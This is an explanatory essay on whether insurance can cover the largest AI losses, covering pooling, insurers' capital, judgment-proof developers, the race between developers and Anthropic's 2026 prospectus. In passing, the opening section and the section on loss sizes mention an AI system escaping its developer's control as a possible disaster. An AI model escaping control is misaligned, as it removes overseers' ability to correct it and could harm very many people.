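# Why the worst AI losses may be uninsurable

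## How insurance works and three ways it can fail

Insurance is a contract that moves an uncertain loss from one party to another. The policyholder pays a fixed premium, usually once a year, and the insurer promises to pay for certain kinds of loss if they happen. The contract restricts this promise through limits, which cap what the insurer will pay per claim or in total, and exclusions, which remove named causes of loss from the policy.

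Companies that develop AI systems buy insurance against lawsuits, theft and fire, as other companies do. Many lawyers and economists hope insurance can also make developers more careful. If courts hold a developer liable for the harm its systems do, and its insurer charges more for riskier systems, the developer saves money by making its systems safer, and regulators don't have to work out in advance which precautions are worth taking. But this may not work for the largest harms. An AI system that helped someone release a pandemic virus, or that escaped its developer's control, could cause losses greater than all insurers together could pay, or even kill everyone who could make a claim.

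### Why pooling works, and when it stops working

An insurer can promise a large payment for a small premium because it makes the same promise to many people. The actuarial course notes *Pooling and Insurance* give the example of a policy with a 1 percent chance of paying $10,000. Its expected loss, the probability multiplied by the payment, is $100. A single policy is still risky, because the insurer will pay either nothing or $10,000. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely outcomes spread around their average, is $995.

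Suppose the insurer sells many such policies and the losses are independent, so that one policyholder's loss makes nobody else's more or less likely. The expected loss per policy stays at $100, but the standard deviation of the average loss shrinks with the square root of the number of policies. It is about $100 with a hundred policies, $10 with ten thousand and $1 with a million. With a million policies, the insurer can charge slightly more than $100 each, plus its running costs, and be almost sure of having enough to pay the claims.

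HMRC's *Economic basis of insurance*, a page in the British tax authority's manual, uses car theft to show how insuring more cars makes an insurer's losses more predictable. If thieves steal one car in ten each year, an insurer of ten cars has about a one-in-four chance of two or more thefts, which would make its bill at least twice what it expected. An insurer of 100,000 cars expects 10,000 thefts, and the chance of more than 10,200 is below 2 percent.

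Pooling protects the insurer because the losses are independent. Suppose the ten thousand $10,000 policies instead covered houses on one fault line, where an earthquake with a yearly chance of 1 percent would destroy every house. The expected loss is still $100 per policy, or $1 million a year in total. In most years the insurer pays nothing, but in the year of the earthquake it owes $100 million. Selling twice as many policies on the same fault doubles both the insurer's income and its loss in an earthquake, so it is no safer. Cutler and Zeckhauser (1999), in *Reinsurance for Catastrophes and Cataclysms*, contrast house fires, which a big enough insurer can diversify on its own, with earthquakes and hurricanes, which it can't.

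Even a weak correlation between losses limits how much an insurer can reduce its risk by adding policies. If every pair of policies has a correlation ρ, the variance of the average loss (the square of its standard deviation) is the variance of one policy multiplied by 1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ, where n is the number of policies. As n grows, this multiplier approaches ρ instead of zero. With a correlation of just 0.01, the average loss on ten thousand of the policies above varies about as much as the average loss on a hundred independent ones. In *The Unholy Trinity*, Kousky and Cooke (2009) use the term "micro-correlations" for correlations that are negligible between any two policies but dangerous across a whole portfolio.

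They also describe fat tails, where the probability of a loss falls only slowly as its size grows. In a standard model, the chance of a loss larger than x is proportional to x raised to the power −α. If α is 1, a loss twice as large is half as likely, so each doubling in size adds the same amount to the expected loss, which is therefore infinite. If α is between 1 and 2, the average is finite but the variance is infinite, and pooling leaves the tail fat even when the losses are independent. Kousky and Cooke tested this on American data for 1980 to 2006. Combining crop losses from random groups of ten counties thinned the tail, but combining flood claims in groups of fifty hardly did. An insurer can protect itself by putting a limit in each policy, which makes its expected cost finite, but the policyholder or the victims then bear the harm above the limit.

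Many AI products run on the same few models, which gives them a common cause of loss. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report by insurers, AI researchers and academics, puts the share of business deployments that depend on three model providers at over 80 percent. An insurer with policies at thousands of unrelated firms may therefore be less diversified than it thinks, because a defect in one model could produce claims from a large share of them at once.

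### What stands behind the promise

Premiums pay for the losses an insurer expects. For worse years, the insurer needs surplus, which is its assets minus its liabilities. IRMI's insurance glossary entry *policyholder surplus* describes this as the insurer's net worth and links it to the insurer's ability to take on new business. Surplus belongs to the owners, who expect a return because they could lose it in a bad year.

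The European Union's Solvency II directive, whose text appears in EIOPA's *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*, requires an insurer to hold enough of its own funds to absorb its unexpected losses over one year with 99.5 percent confidence. This means the chance of losses exhausting those funds in a given year should be no more than 1 in 200.

The rule makes disaster cover expensive. The earthquake insurer above faces a 1-in-100 event, so it needs the full $100 million at hand. Premiums supply $1 million and investors supply the other $99 million. Suppose investors want an extra 5 percent a year for putting that money at risk. That adds about $5 million a year, which raises the premium from $100 a house to roughly $600, six times the expected loss. As Kousky (2018) notes, such rates can look far too high in years without a disaster.

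The same rule limits how often an insurer may fail, but not how badly. If the earthquake had a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, the standard applied to that risk alone would require no capital for it. An insurer can therefore satisfy its regulator and still be unable to pay its claims after one very rare disaster.

Insurers pass on part of their risk by buying reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. In one common form, the insurer might pay the first $500,000 of a loss and its reinsurer the next $1.5 million. Reinsurance also lets a California insurer swap some of its earthquake risk for a Florida insurer's hurricane risk, so that no single event ruins either. But reinsurance spreads a loss across the industry, so it helps only when the loss is small relative to the industry's capital. Cutler and Zeckhauser use "cataclysm" for an event that strains the reserves of insurers and reinsurers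 worldwide, and conclude that either wider financial markets or governments must cover it.

Catastrophe bonds are one way to reach those wider markets. Investors buy the bond and earn interest, but their money goes to the insurer if a defined disaster happens, such as an earthquake that reaches magnitude 7.0 (Chicago Fed, 2018). A trust holds the money from the start, so the insurer doesn't depend on the investors being able to pay later. This arrangement is expensive, and according to Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, such bonds supply only about 0.5 percent of cover in the cyber insurance market. It is harder to say whether investors would take on the risk of AI disasters.

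Surplus, reinsurance and bonds together determine capacity, the most that insurers can and will promise to pay for a given risk. An insurer with $10 billion of surplus will not risk all of it on one AI developer, because it also needs that surplus to pay claims from homeowners and drivers.

### Why liability insurance might make developers safer

First-party insurance covers the policyholder's own property and operations, such as a database that its AI agent deletes. Liability insurance covers what the policyholder owes to others, such as a customer or bystander who sues after the agent harms them. Insurance would make AI safer mainly through liability cover, because a company already has reason to protect its own property but pays for harm to outsiders only when the law makes it pay. Economists say that a company has internalised a risk when it bears the full expected cost.

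If an AI system has a 1 percent chance each year of doing $1 billion of harm to outsiders, the expected loss is $10 million a year, and an insurer that covers all of it must charge at least that. Better safeguards that halve the chance would let the insurer cut the annual premium by $5 million, provided it can see the safeguards and trusts them. The developer will then pay up to $5 million a year for the safeguards, which equals the reduction in expected harm to the public. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes risk-based premiums as drawing expected losses forward in time. A manager who might ignore a remote disaster has to budget for the premium this year.

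Insurance can also make accidents more likely, because a company that no longer pays for its accidents has less reason to prevent them. This problem is known as moral hazard. In Trout's model, insurance reduces harm only where companies were already taking too little care, and only if the insurer's monitoring and pricing more than offset the moral hazard. Liability insurers can also reduce their payouts by preventing lawsuits as well as by preventing accidents. After some cyberattacks, insurers have supplied lawyers who kept the investigators' findings from the victim company to avoid creating evidence of negligence.

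The scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff conclude that liability insurers are unlikely to price AI risks in a way that rewards safety. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that even a crude premium, based on a company's size and how widely it deploys its systems, would make it pay more for taking more risk. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up in the AI insurance business.)

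That reply is reasonable for losses the policy covers. But if the policy in the example has a $100 million limit, the insurer's expected cost drops from $10 million a year to $1 million. The safeguards then save the developer about $500,000 in premium, a tenth of what they are worth. The developer is still liable for the other $900 million, but that liability deters it only if it could pay. Lawyers call a company that couldn't pay "judgment-proof". If the policy excludes a cause of loss entirely, the premium gives the developer no incentive to prevent it.

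### Three meanings of "uninsurable"

People call a risk uninsurable for different reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Insurance can fail because a loss is larger than the capital available to cover it. Jaffee and Russell, in *Catastrophe Insurance, Capital Markets and Uninsurable Risks*, argue that private markets for disaster cover fail mainly because insurers cannot arrange in advance for enough money to settle one very large loss. This can happen even when the insurer knows the odds well and the customer is happy to pay. More capital, from any source, would solve the problem.

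A risk can also be uninsurable because no price suits both sides. The insurer's lowest price has to cover the expected loss, the cost of capital and a margin for uncertainty, while the customer won't pay much more than it thinks the cover is worth. Suppose a developer seeks $1 billion of cover and puts the yearly chance of disaster at 1 in 1,000, which implies an expected loss of $1 million. An insurer that can't rule out a chance of 1 in 50 has to allow for an expected loss of $20 million. They won't agree on a price, even if both have plenty of money. Better evidence about the risk might close the gap, but secrecy widens it because an insurer that knows less than its customers has to fear that the most dangerous ones are the most eager to buy.

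Researchers disagree about how serious this problem is for AI. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues warn that the length of tasks AI agents can complete unaided doubles roughly every four months, so risk models built on past claims will always lag behind. Trout grants that the speed of change is a difficulty but gives little weight to the lack of data. Trout argues that every new risk lacks a loss history, and that engineers can cheaply attack an AI system to see how it fails, which nobody could do with a nuclear power station.

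The third way insurance can fail is that a disaster leaves nobody to pay claims or nobody to receive the money. It might destroy the insurers along with the courts and banks they use to settle claims, or it might kill the people the policy was meant to compensate. More capital or a better estimate of the odds would not get these claims paid.

### The size of AI losses

The AI losses that have reached the courts so far are very small compared with the worst that could occur. For the larger losses, the only available comparisons are with other kinds of disasters, which both Trout and Trout, Koyejo and colleagues provide.

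| Size of loss | Example or yardstick | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday | Air Canada's chatbot invents a refund policy, and the airline has to honour it | One customer's discount |
| Large | A Minnesota solar company sues Google over false statements in its AI search results | Tens of millions of dollars in lost contracts |
| Catastrophic | The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017; the faulty CrowdStrike software update of 2024 | $10 billion; some tens of billions |
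| Societal-scale | The attacks of September 11, 2001; the COVID-19 pandemic | $150 billion; $20 trillion (United States only) |
| Existential | Human extinction, or a collapse without recovery | No meaningful figure |

Insurers call a loss catastrophic if it is rare, comes from one event or one common cause, and reaches at least a few hundred million dollars. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues think that businesses using AI agents could buy cover with limits in the billions by 2030 if the industry pools its data and agrees on standards. They expect private markets to cope, under strain, with catastrophes in the low tens of billions. Larger losses are societal-scale, which means that private insurers could not be expected to cover them, although society would still function. Their report also uses $50 billion as a rule of thumb for the boundary, so a $30 billion disaster could count as either catastrophic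 or societal-scale.

A disaster's total cost also differs from what insurers pay. Of the $150 billion cost of September 11, about $56 billion was for lives and property, and most of the rest was lost economic activity.

Around that border, a shortage of capital starts to prevent coverage. Disagreement over price can stop the sale of even a policy with a modest limit. Some experts warn that a loss of control over advanced AI could end in human extinction. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues accept that no institution can insure that outcome, but they suggest that covering smaller disasters that tend to share its causes might still help to control the risk.

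## Anthropic's 2026 prospectus and developers that cannot pay for the harm they cause

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, published a prospectus, the document an American company must file before it first sells shares to the public. The risks it listed for investors included an AI disaster. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports the company's warning that no single insurer may be able to cover the harm, and that even "the insurance industry in the aggregate" may lack the capital. Anthropic added that insurers may also lack the expertise to judge the risk, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

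The warning is weak evidence about how large AI losses will be. Companies have a legal reason to list every danger they can think of, because shareholders may sue if a company withholds one. The quoted passage also gives no figure for the harm or for insurers' capacity. But it does suggest that a leading developer isn't counting on insurance to pay for the worst accidents. Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, quotes Anthropic's plainer admission that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage".

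### The cover developers have now

Developers mostly rely on ordinary business policies. Trout describes three that may cover harm to others. Technology errors and omissions insurance may pay if a customer sues over bad advice or faulty code from an AI agent. Commercial general liability insurance covers injuries and property damage. Some cyber policies may pay if an agent creates a security hole. Few of these policies mention AI, so an insurer could dispute a claim, but courts tend to read unclear wording in the policyholder's favour. Insurance brokers generally expect the policies to cover most of the small AI losses seen so far.

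Such policies may not fully cover large losses. Nearly all of them exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure, and they limit the payment for each claim. Trout gives the example of a company with a $5 million limit per claim. If a data breach affects 100,000 customers and leads to 50 lawsuits, the insurer still pays at most $5 million, because all the lawsuits come from one error.

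Even the best-known developers have little insurance cover. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts OpenAI's cover at roughly $300 million, based on press reports. A few insurers sell policies written specifically for AI, but these pay out at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. EconoFact cites a 2025 *Financial Times* report that OpenAI could not get as much cover as its lawsuits might require.

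Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case brought by authors, several times OpenAI's reported insurance cover. CSIS says the money came from Anthropic's own balance sheet, whereas Semafor, citing the *Financial Times*, says only some of it was the company's own. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that insurance did not pay for all of it, and EconoFact calls the exact split unclear. A dispute about books, in which nobody was hurt, therefore cost more than insurers would cover. Anthropic could still afford the settlement, so the case is evidence of thin insurance rather than of a company unable to pay.

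Some developers have considered self-insurance, which means setting aside investors' money for future claims. This may help them pay, but no outsider then examines their systems or charges them more for taking risks.

If a court holds a developer liable for a loss that exceeds its insurance cover, the developer has to pay the rest. Contracts can shift some of the loss to others. CSIS notes that AI vendors cap what they owe to business customers, who may in turn leave consumers with part of the loss. But Sellers reports that Anthropic's prospectus discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses without a limit.

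If the developer goes bankrupt, its victims have to share its remaining assets with its other creditors. They bear the rest of the loss unless their own insurers or the government help. Trout argues that governments cannot credibly promise to refuse help after a major disaster, so taxpayers already in effect insure the industry for free.

### Why a company that can't pay takes too little care

In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell analysed how people and companies behave when they could cause more harm than they can pay for. They are liable for the full cost of an accident but can lose only what they own. A company with $50 billion in assets therefore treats a $500 billion accident much like a $50 billion one.

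Suppose a developer has $50 billion of assets and a 1 percent chance each year of causing a $500 billion accident. It could take a precaution that costs $1 billion a year and cuts the chance to 0.5 percent. The expected harm to society would fall from $5 billion a year to $2.5 billion, so the precaution is worth two and a half times its cost. But the developer's expected payment would fall only from $500 million a year to $250 million. If it cares only about money, it won't take the precaution, because the saving is less than the cost.

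Let x be the yearly spending on care and p(x) the chance of an accident, which falls as x rises. If an accident causes harm L, society does best when x + p(x)L is smallest. A company whose assets A are less than L instead minimises x + p(x)A. The smaller A is compared with L, the less care the company takes. The precaution in the example would pay for itself only if the company had at least $200 billion to lose, because 0.5 percent of $200 billion is $1 billion.

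That calculation assumes strict liability, under which a developer pays for an accident however careful it was. Shavell also considered negligence, under which it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Negligence gives a stronger incentive to take the precaution, because if courts regard the precaution as reasonable, a developer that takes it owes nothing even when the accident happens. A company with $50 billion would save its whole expected payment of $500 million, which still isn't enough to justify the precaution, but a company with more than $100 billion would save enough. The incentive depends on courts being able to work out afterwards what a careful developer would have done, which is hard with a new technology.

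Companies in this position also have little reason to buy enough insurance. An insurer covering the whole $500 billion would have to charge at least $5 billion a year, while the uninsured developer expects to pay only $500 million a year. Most of the premium would protect other people, so Trout and others propose making insurance compulsory. But a law can't require more cover than insurers will sell, and Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion. If the developer had to add a $20 billion policy to its own $50 billion, the precaution would save it at most $350 million a year, still only about a third of what the precaution costs.

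A lack of assets can encourage care, because money spent on safety is no longer available to pay victims, who therefore bear part of the cost of that spending after an accident. Trout credits this point to the economist T. Randolph Beard. The effect is tiny when disasters are rare. In the example, a developer that spends $1 billion on the precaution has $49 billion left to lose, which reduces its expected payment by another $5 million.

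The evidence that companies behave this way comes mostly from environmental damage. Trout cites work by Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins on long-term hazards and by Judson Boomhower on drilling as strong evidence of the problem. He also takes Boomhower's results to show that compulsory insurance can help. Those harms are much smaller than the AI losses at issue here, and insurers could cover a larger share of them.

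### Limited liability and the race between developers

Shareholders are even better protected than the company. Under limited liability, someone who buys $1,000 of shares can lose that $1,000 but owes nothing more, whatever harm the company does. This lets people invest in a business without watching over it every day. It also means shareholders receive the profits from a risky decision while strangers bear most of the possible loss.

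Suppose the developer with $50 billion could earn an extra $2 billion by releasing a model early, with a 1 percent chance that the model causes $500 billion of harm. Even if the whole $2 billion benefits society, the expected harm of $5 billion outweighs it. But the shareholders can lose only the company's $50 billion, so their expected loss is $500 million and they come out $1.5 billion ahead on average. They might reasonably want the company to go ahead even if they agree with its safety researchers about the odds.

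Competition makes caution more expensive for the developer than it is for society. Suppose the $1 billion precaution also delays a model by a few months, and the developer loses $2 billion in profit to a rival. Customers still get an AI system and the rival gets the profit, so the cost to society remains about $1 billion. But the precaution now costs the developer $3 billion. Even if the developer had enough assets or insurance to pay for the whole accident, it would refuse to take the precaution, because doing so reduces the expected harm by only $2.5 billion.

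Anthropic's prospectus contains some evidence of this pressure. The company warned investors that delaying or restricting a model for further safety testing could hurt its competitive position, EconoTimes reports. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), a writer on AI, reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic plans to use AI to speed up its own AI research and expects to lose to rivals if it fails. Mowshowitz also concludes that the company won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

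Competition encourages some safety work. Trout points out that customers dislike chatbots that invent facts, so a developer that solved the problem would win business. Preventing rare disasters that mainly hurt outsiders brings no such reward. As signs of neglect, Trout cites reports that developers had rushed tests for dangerous abilities or finished them after releasing a model, and OpenAI's decision to disband its team for controlling future superhuman systems. In one survey, 70 percent of machine learning researchers wanted safety research to have higher priority. These signs are indirect, since a hurried test might still be a good one and a survey can't establish how much research is enough, but they fit the economic prediction.

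### Can the largest developers pay?

In earlier work, Trout treated a lack of assets as the main problem, but now doubts this after examining the developers' finances. Trout considered whether they could survive an unexpected $20 billion bill, an amount chosen because insurers could plausibly cover most or all of it.

Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta and Amazon passed easily. In mid-2025 each was very profitable and had net assets worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere would probably have gone bankrupt. Trout was unsure about OpenAI, which investors valued at $300 billion in March 2025 although it had lost an estimated $5 billion the year before. OpenAI might have raised the money from investors, or they might have rushed to sell their shares. Anthropic was then worth about $60 billion, and Trout thought it was the most likely of the smaller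 start-ups to avoid bankruptcy by raising more money.

Tully (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that Anthropic now holds $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, and Mowshowitz puts the total at $131 billion. Trout had predicted that the start-ups would end up either very judgment-proof or not judgment-proof at all. Anthropic now looks able to pay for a $20 billion accident.

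If the largest developers can pay, their failure to take enough care needs another explanation. Trout emphasises the race for customers, along with three further problems:

- A developer pays the full cost of basic safety research, while its rivals can often use the results for free.
- An accident at one company could damage the reputation of the whole industry, as the Three Mile Island accident did for nuclear power, so each company bears only part of the damage.
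- Founders of young companies tend to be overconfident, and people often treat a very small chance as if it were zero.

Trout thinks the chief executives of OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI would not behave very differently if the law required the companies to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. This is an intuition rather than a finding, but the earlier example of a delayed model supports it, because the developer in that example refused the precaution even with unlimited assets.

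On this view, insurance could still be useful when developers are rich. An insurer that covers several rivals has no stake in which one wins, only in how much harm they cause. It could require a minimum level of safety from all of them, or pay for research that none would fund alone. But an insurer with a $20 billion policy would lose no more in a $500 billion accident than in a $20 billion one.

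### The fear of losing future profits

Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric challenged the standard account in *Abatement, Care, and Compliance by Firms in Financial Distress* (2017). When an accident bankrupts a company, its owners lose its future profits as well as its present assets, whether it closes or its creditors take it over. A profitable company may therefore be much more careful than one would expect from its present assets alone.

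If the developer in the original example expects future profits worth $200 billion today, on top of its $50 billion of assets, a ruinous accident would cost its owners $250 billion. Cutting the yearly chance of an accident from 1 percent to 0.5 percent would save them an expected $1.25 billion a year, which is more than the precaution's $1 billion cost. The owners would therefore gain financially from taking the precaution, even though the developer could still compensate only a tenth of the harm.

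In Evans and Gilpatric's model, as Trout describes it, how much care a company takes depends on what is most likely to bankrupt it. A company threatened mainly by a huge legal bill may take more care than would be best for society. If the main threat is ordinary commercial failure, spending on safety brings bankruptcy closer, and the company may take less care than Shavell's account predicts.

In the example, the precaution leaves the owners $250 million better off each year. Suppose it also makes the developer slightly more likely to lose the race with its rivals, which would cost the owners the same $250 billion. Raising that chance by just 0.1 percentage points a year would cancel the gain. Trout thinks the danger of falling behind matters more to many start-ups than that of a rare lawsuit, so the wish to survive probably makes them less careful about disasters.

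Evans and Gilpatric doubt that insurance would help companies in financial trouble, and prefer requiring companies to hold a minimum amount of assets. Trout objects that this rule would put a company in more danger of closing, because it would be forced to close if its assets fell below the minimum. Besides adjusting the premium, insurers can inspect a developer and refuse to cover it. But Trout concedes that insurers would probably raise the minimum level of care rather than bring every company up to the ideal level.

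### Accidents of $20 billion, $500 billion and human extinction

Both replies are less reassuring for larger accidents. The table shows how much society and the developer with $50 billion of assets would each gain per year from cutting the chance of an accident from 1 percent to 0.5 percent.

| Accident | Value to society | Value to a developer that counts only its assets | Value if it also counts $200 billion of future profits |
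|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.1 billion |
| $500 billion | $2.5 billion | $0.25 billion | $1.25 billion |
| Human extinction | No meaningful figure | $0.25 billion | $1.25 billion |

A $20 billion accident wouldn't bankrupt this developer. Its owners would keep their future profits but pay for all the harm, so its incentive matches society's even without insurance. The same is probably true of Google and Anthropic. According to *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026), only Google and Berkshire Hathaway held more cash than Anthropic among non-bank companies at the end of June 2026. OpenAI is harder to judge because the figures in Trout's analysis are from 2025, before another year of rapid growth and heavy spending across the industry. Compulsory insurance would do the most to make up for a lack of assets at smaller developers,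 which have less to lose.

Anthropic's $122 billion would cover only about a quarter of a $500 billion accident. Tully reported before the share sale that the sale was expected to raise another $100 billion, which would let the company cover a little under half. It could not rely on its income for the rest. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 but made an operating loss.

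Victims would also have to compete with Anthropic's suppliers. In October the company disclosed $630 billion of contracts for computing power, and Tully calculates that it can't cancel about $441 billion of them. If victims with $500 billion of claims and suppliers with $441 billion shared $122 billion in proportion to their claims, each would receive about 13 cents on the dollar, and the victims would receive about $65 billion in total. Victims might receive more than this, because suppliers could rent the computers to someone else and claim less. But the company's commitments have grown. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) gives the total in the amended prospectus, including purchases and leases.

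OpenAI's value in March 2025 was less than a $500 billion bill for harm. Google could pay much more of that bill, perhaps over several years, but Trout's figures don't show that it could pay all of it. A parent company can also limit its liability by doing risky work through a subsidiary, whose debts it normally doesn't owe.

The fear of losing future profits might be a stronger incentive than the table suggests. Tully reports that investors were expected to value Anthropic at $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion, mostly because of the profits they hope it will earn. If an accident would wipe out $1.8 trillion of value, halving the chance of that accident is worth $9 billion a year to the owners, more than three times what it is worth to society. On these numbers, a developer motivated only by this fear might be too careful.

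But the owners could lose the same $1.8 trillion by falling behind. If the $1 billion precaution raised the yearly chance of that loss by a little under half a percentage point, it would no longer be worth taking. A higher valuation gives the owners more to lose from both an accident and a delay, so it isn't enough to predict which one a developer will fear more. The owners might also expect a government rescue. Japan's government kept the electricity company TEPCO in business after the Fukushima nuclear accident, and a government that depends on a developer's AI could do the same for that developer.

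Human extinction would leave no court to order damages and no one to receive them. The developer's owners would lose their company, but that loss is tiny compared with the harm. If each of eight billion lives were worth only $1 million, cutting the yearly chance of extinction by half a percentage point would be worth $40 trillion a year. The same cut would be worth about $9 billion a year to the owners of a $1.8 trillion company, less than a four-thousandth as much.

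The people who run AI companies would die too, so they have a reason to be careful that doesn't depend on the law. Nolan reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent. Yet a developer that expects its rivals to build dangerous systems anyway may think that if it stopped, it would lose the race without making anyone much safer. It may even believe that the world is safer if it stays ahead.

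Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, according to its *Form S-1* (2026), so it has a duty to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people its conduct affects. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect most of its board. This duty and the trust's power may lead Anthropic to take precautions that cost it more than they save. But Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where large shareholders can sue to enforce the duty and the people an accident might harm cannot.

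## A large AI catastrophe compared with the world's insurance capital

Anthropic warned investors that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capital to cover an AI disaster, but it gave no figures. Insurers' published accounts make it possible to check the warning for disasters of a particular size. Insurers have enough capital to pay for a cyberattack by AI agents that does $100 billion of damage. A pandemic from an AI-designed virus that does $1 trillion of damage would take most of what American insurers own, which they need for fires, storms and car crashes. In practice, insurers would probably pay only a small part of either bill, because they sell so little cover against losses like these.

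### How much capital insurers have

American property and casualty insurers, which cover homes, cars, businesses and liability, had a surplus of about $1.1 trillion in 2023, the figure Trout uses. By mid-2026 the surplus had reached $1.30 trillion, according to Verisk's *U.S. P&C Insurers Post Strong Underwriting Gains Through First Half of 2026* (2026). Verisk, an insurance data company, and a trade association estimated this total from statements that private insurers file with regulators. It includes US-based reinsurers but excludes foreign insurers and government schemes.

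Reinsurance capital worldwide was $800 billion in mid-2026, according to an estimate from the insurance broker Aon reported in Jimenez-Sanchez's *Record $800bn reinsurance capital offers insurers growth opportunities heading into 1.1* (2026). Most of this belongs to reinsurers' own shareholders. Aon's *Reinsurance Market Dynamics* (2026) counts $790 billion at the end of March, of which $141 billion came from outside investors through catastrophe bonds and similar contracts. Other brokers count differently. ProgramBusiness' *Reinsurance Capital Hits Record $648 Billion in 2025, Gallagher Re Reports* (2026) says Gallagher Re found $648 billion of capital dedicated to reinsurance at the end of 2025. Aon's total for the same date was $785 billion.

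Catastrophe bonds came to $67.6 billion in late November 2026, according to Artemis, a news service that tracks them. Adding these figures together would count some money twice, because the reinsurance total includes the bonds and both of the larger totals include American reinsurers.

| Source of money | Amount | Size of a $100 billion disaster by comparison | Size of a $1 trillion disaster by comparison |
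|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus of US property and casualty insurers, mid-2026 | $1.30 trillion | 8 percent | 77 percent |
| Reinsurance capital worldwide, mid-2026 | $800 billion | 13 percent | 125 percent |
| Catastrophe bonds, November 2026 | $67.6 billion | 1.5 times as large | 15 times as large |
| Most cover one company can buy (Trout's estimate) | $20 billion | 5 times as large | 50 times as large |

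Insurers also have other disasters to pay for. Verisk estimates from its models that insured catastrophe losses average $171 billion a year worldwide, about two-thirds of it in the United States. Premiums should cover the average, but an AI disaster could come in the same year as a bad hurricane season.

### How large an AI disaster could be

No AI accident has yet cost anything like $100 billion. The nearest recent comparison is the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a security company's faulty update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Parametrix, a firm that models and insures cloud outages, estimated that the outage cost the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, $5.4 billion in direct losses, excluding Microsoft. It expected insurance to cover only 10 to 20 percent of that because the companies' policies had large deductibles and low limits, leaving more than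 $4 billion uninsured. Parametrix published these figures within a week, based on a model rather than a count of claims. They also exclude smaller companies and the rest of the world, which is why estimates of the total cost run into the tens of billions.

If insurers covered the same share of losses from a $100 billion cyberattack, they would owe $10 billion to $20 billion. They have paid more than that for single hurricanes.

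Economists get much larger numbers when they count lost output as well as direct damage. In 2023 Lloyd's of London, a market where many insurers share large risks, published a scenario with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies in which hackers attack a major payments system. Lloyd's and the Centre compared expected economic growth with and without the attack, and estimated that the attack would reduce world output by $3.5 trillion over five years. Their estimates ranged from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion, depending on the attack's severity.

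In a July 2026 report, Trout and colleagues similarly argue that an AI disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could erase several trillion dollars of American output over five years. Insurers might suddenly stop covering anything involving AI, businesses might stop adopting it, governments might restrict it, and investors might pull out. Their closest precedent is the collapse of terrorism insurance after September 11, which stalled large construction projects until the government stepped in.

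This estimate depends on people's reactions, which are harder to predict than the damage itself. It also assumes that the economy relies on AI enough for a loss of confidence to do great harm. Trout, the lead author, works for a company that sells AI insurance and would benefit if businesses and governments took the warning seriously. According to the report, his co-authors, who include employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, don't necessarily endorse all of its claims.

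Insurers would not owe most of the lost output in either scenario. A company that doesn't hire someone because the economy is weak has no claim under any policy and usually has nobody to sue. Suppose an AI disaster does $100 billion of direct damage and costs $3 trillion in output. Even if insurers paid for all the direct damage, they would cover only about 3 percent of the total loss. Insurers would therefore owe much less than the $3.5 trillion in the Lloyd's scenario, even if that figure is a good estimate of what society would lose.

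Under the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, the government agrees to share the cost of large attacks with insurers, and each year the Treasury asks them to estimate what a hypothetical attack would cost. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) describe the 2026 exercise, in which terrorists crash a fuel-laden cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. Each insurer estimates the losses on its own policies, and the Treasury receives the combined results. The total for one modelled attack on nuclear power plants was more than $240 billion.

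Carpenter and colleagues want a similar exercise for AI. They accept that an AI disaster might be global and might set off other disasters, which would make it harder to estimate than a plane crash at a known location. But insurers already have to estimate the cost of cyberattacks and biological weapons when AI isn't the cause, and they could reuse much of that work.

The $1 trillion figure for the disaster is a round number that is not based on a scenario of this kind. It is not absurdly large, though, since COVID-19 cost the United States about 20 times as much.

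### What insurers could pay if they owed the money

In the 1990s, American insurers had more than $300 billion of equity capital, but Cummins, Doherty and Lo (2002), in *Can Insurers Pay for the "Big One"?*, pointed out that their ability to pay for a $100 billion hurricane or earthquake depended on which insurers owed the money. Suppose two insurers have $60 billion each and a disaster costs $100 billion. If each owes $50 billion, they can pay everything. If one owes $90 billion and the other $10 billion, the first goes bankrupt after paying $60 billion, and its policyholders lose $30 billion. The second insurer still has $50 billion after paying its own claims, but it doesn't owe that money to its competitor's customers.

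An insurer can pay at most its expected losses, which its premiums cover, plus its surplus. Each insurer pays what it owes up to that limit, and the industry pays the sum of these amounts. Cummins and colleagues proved that the industry pays the most when every insurer bears a fixed share of the industry's total losses. Insurers can move towards this ideal by trading risks through reinsurance, but in the ten years before the study, reinsurance cost on average 65 percent more than the losses it was expected to cover.

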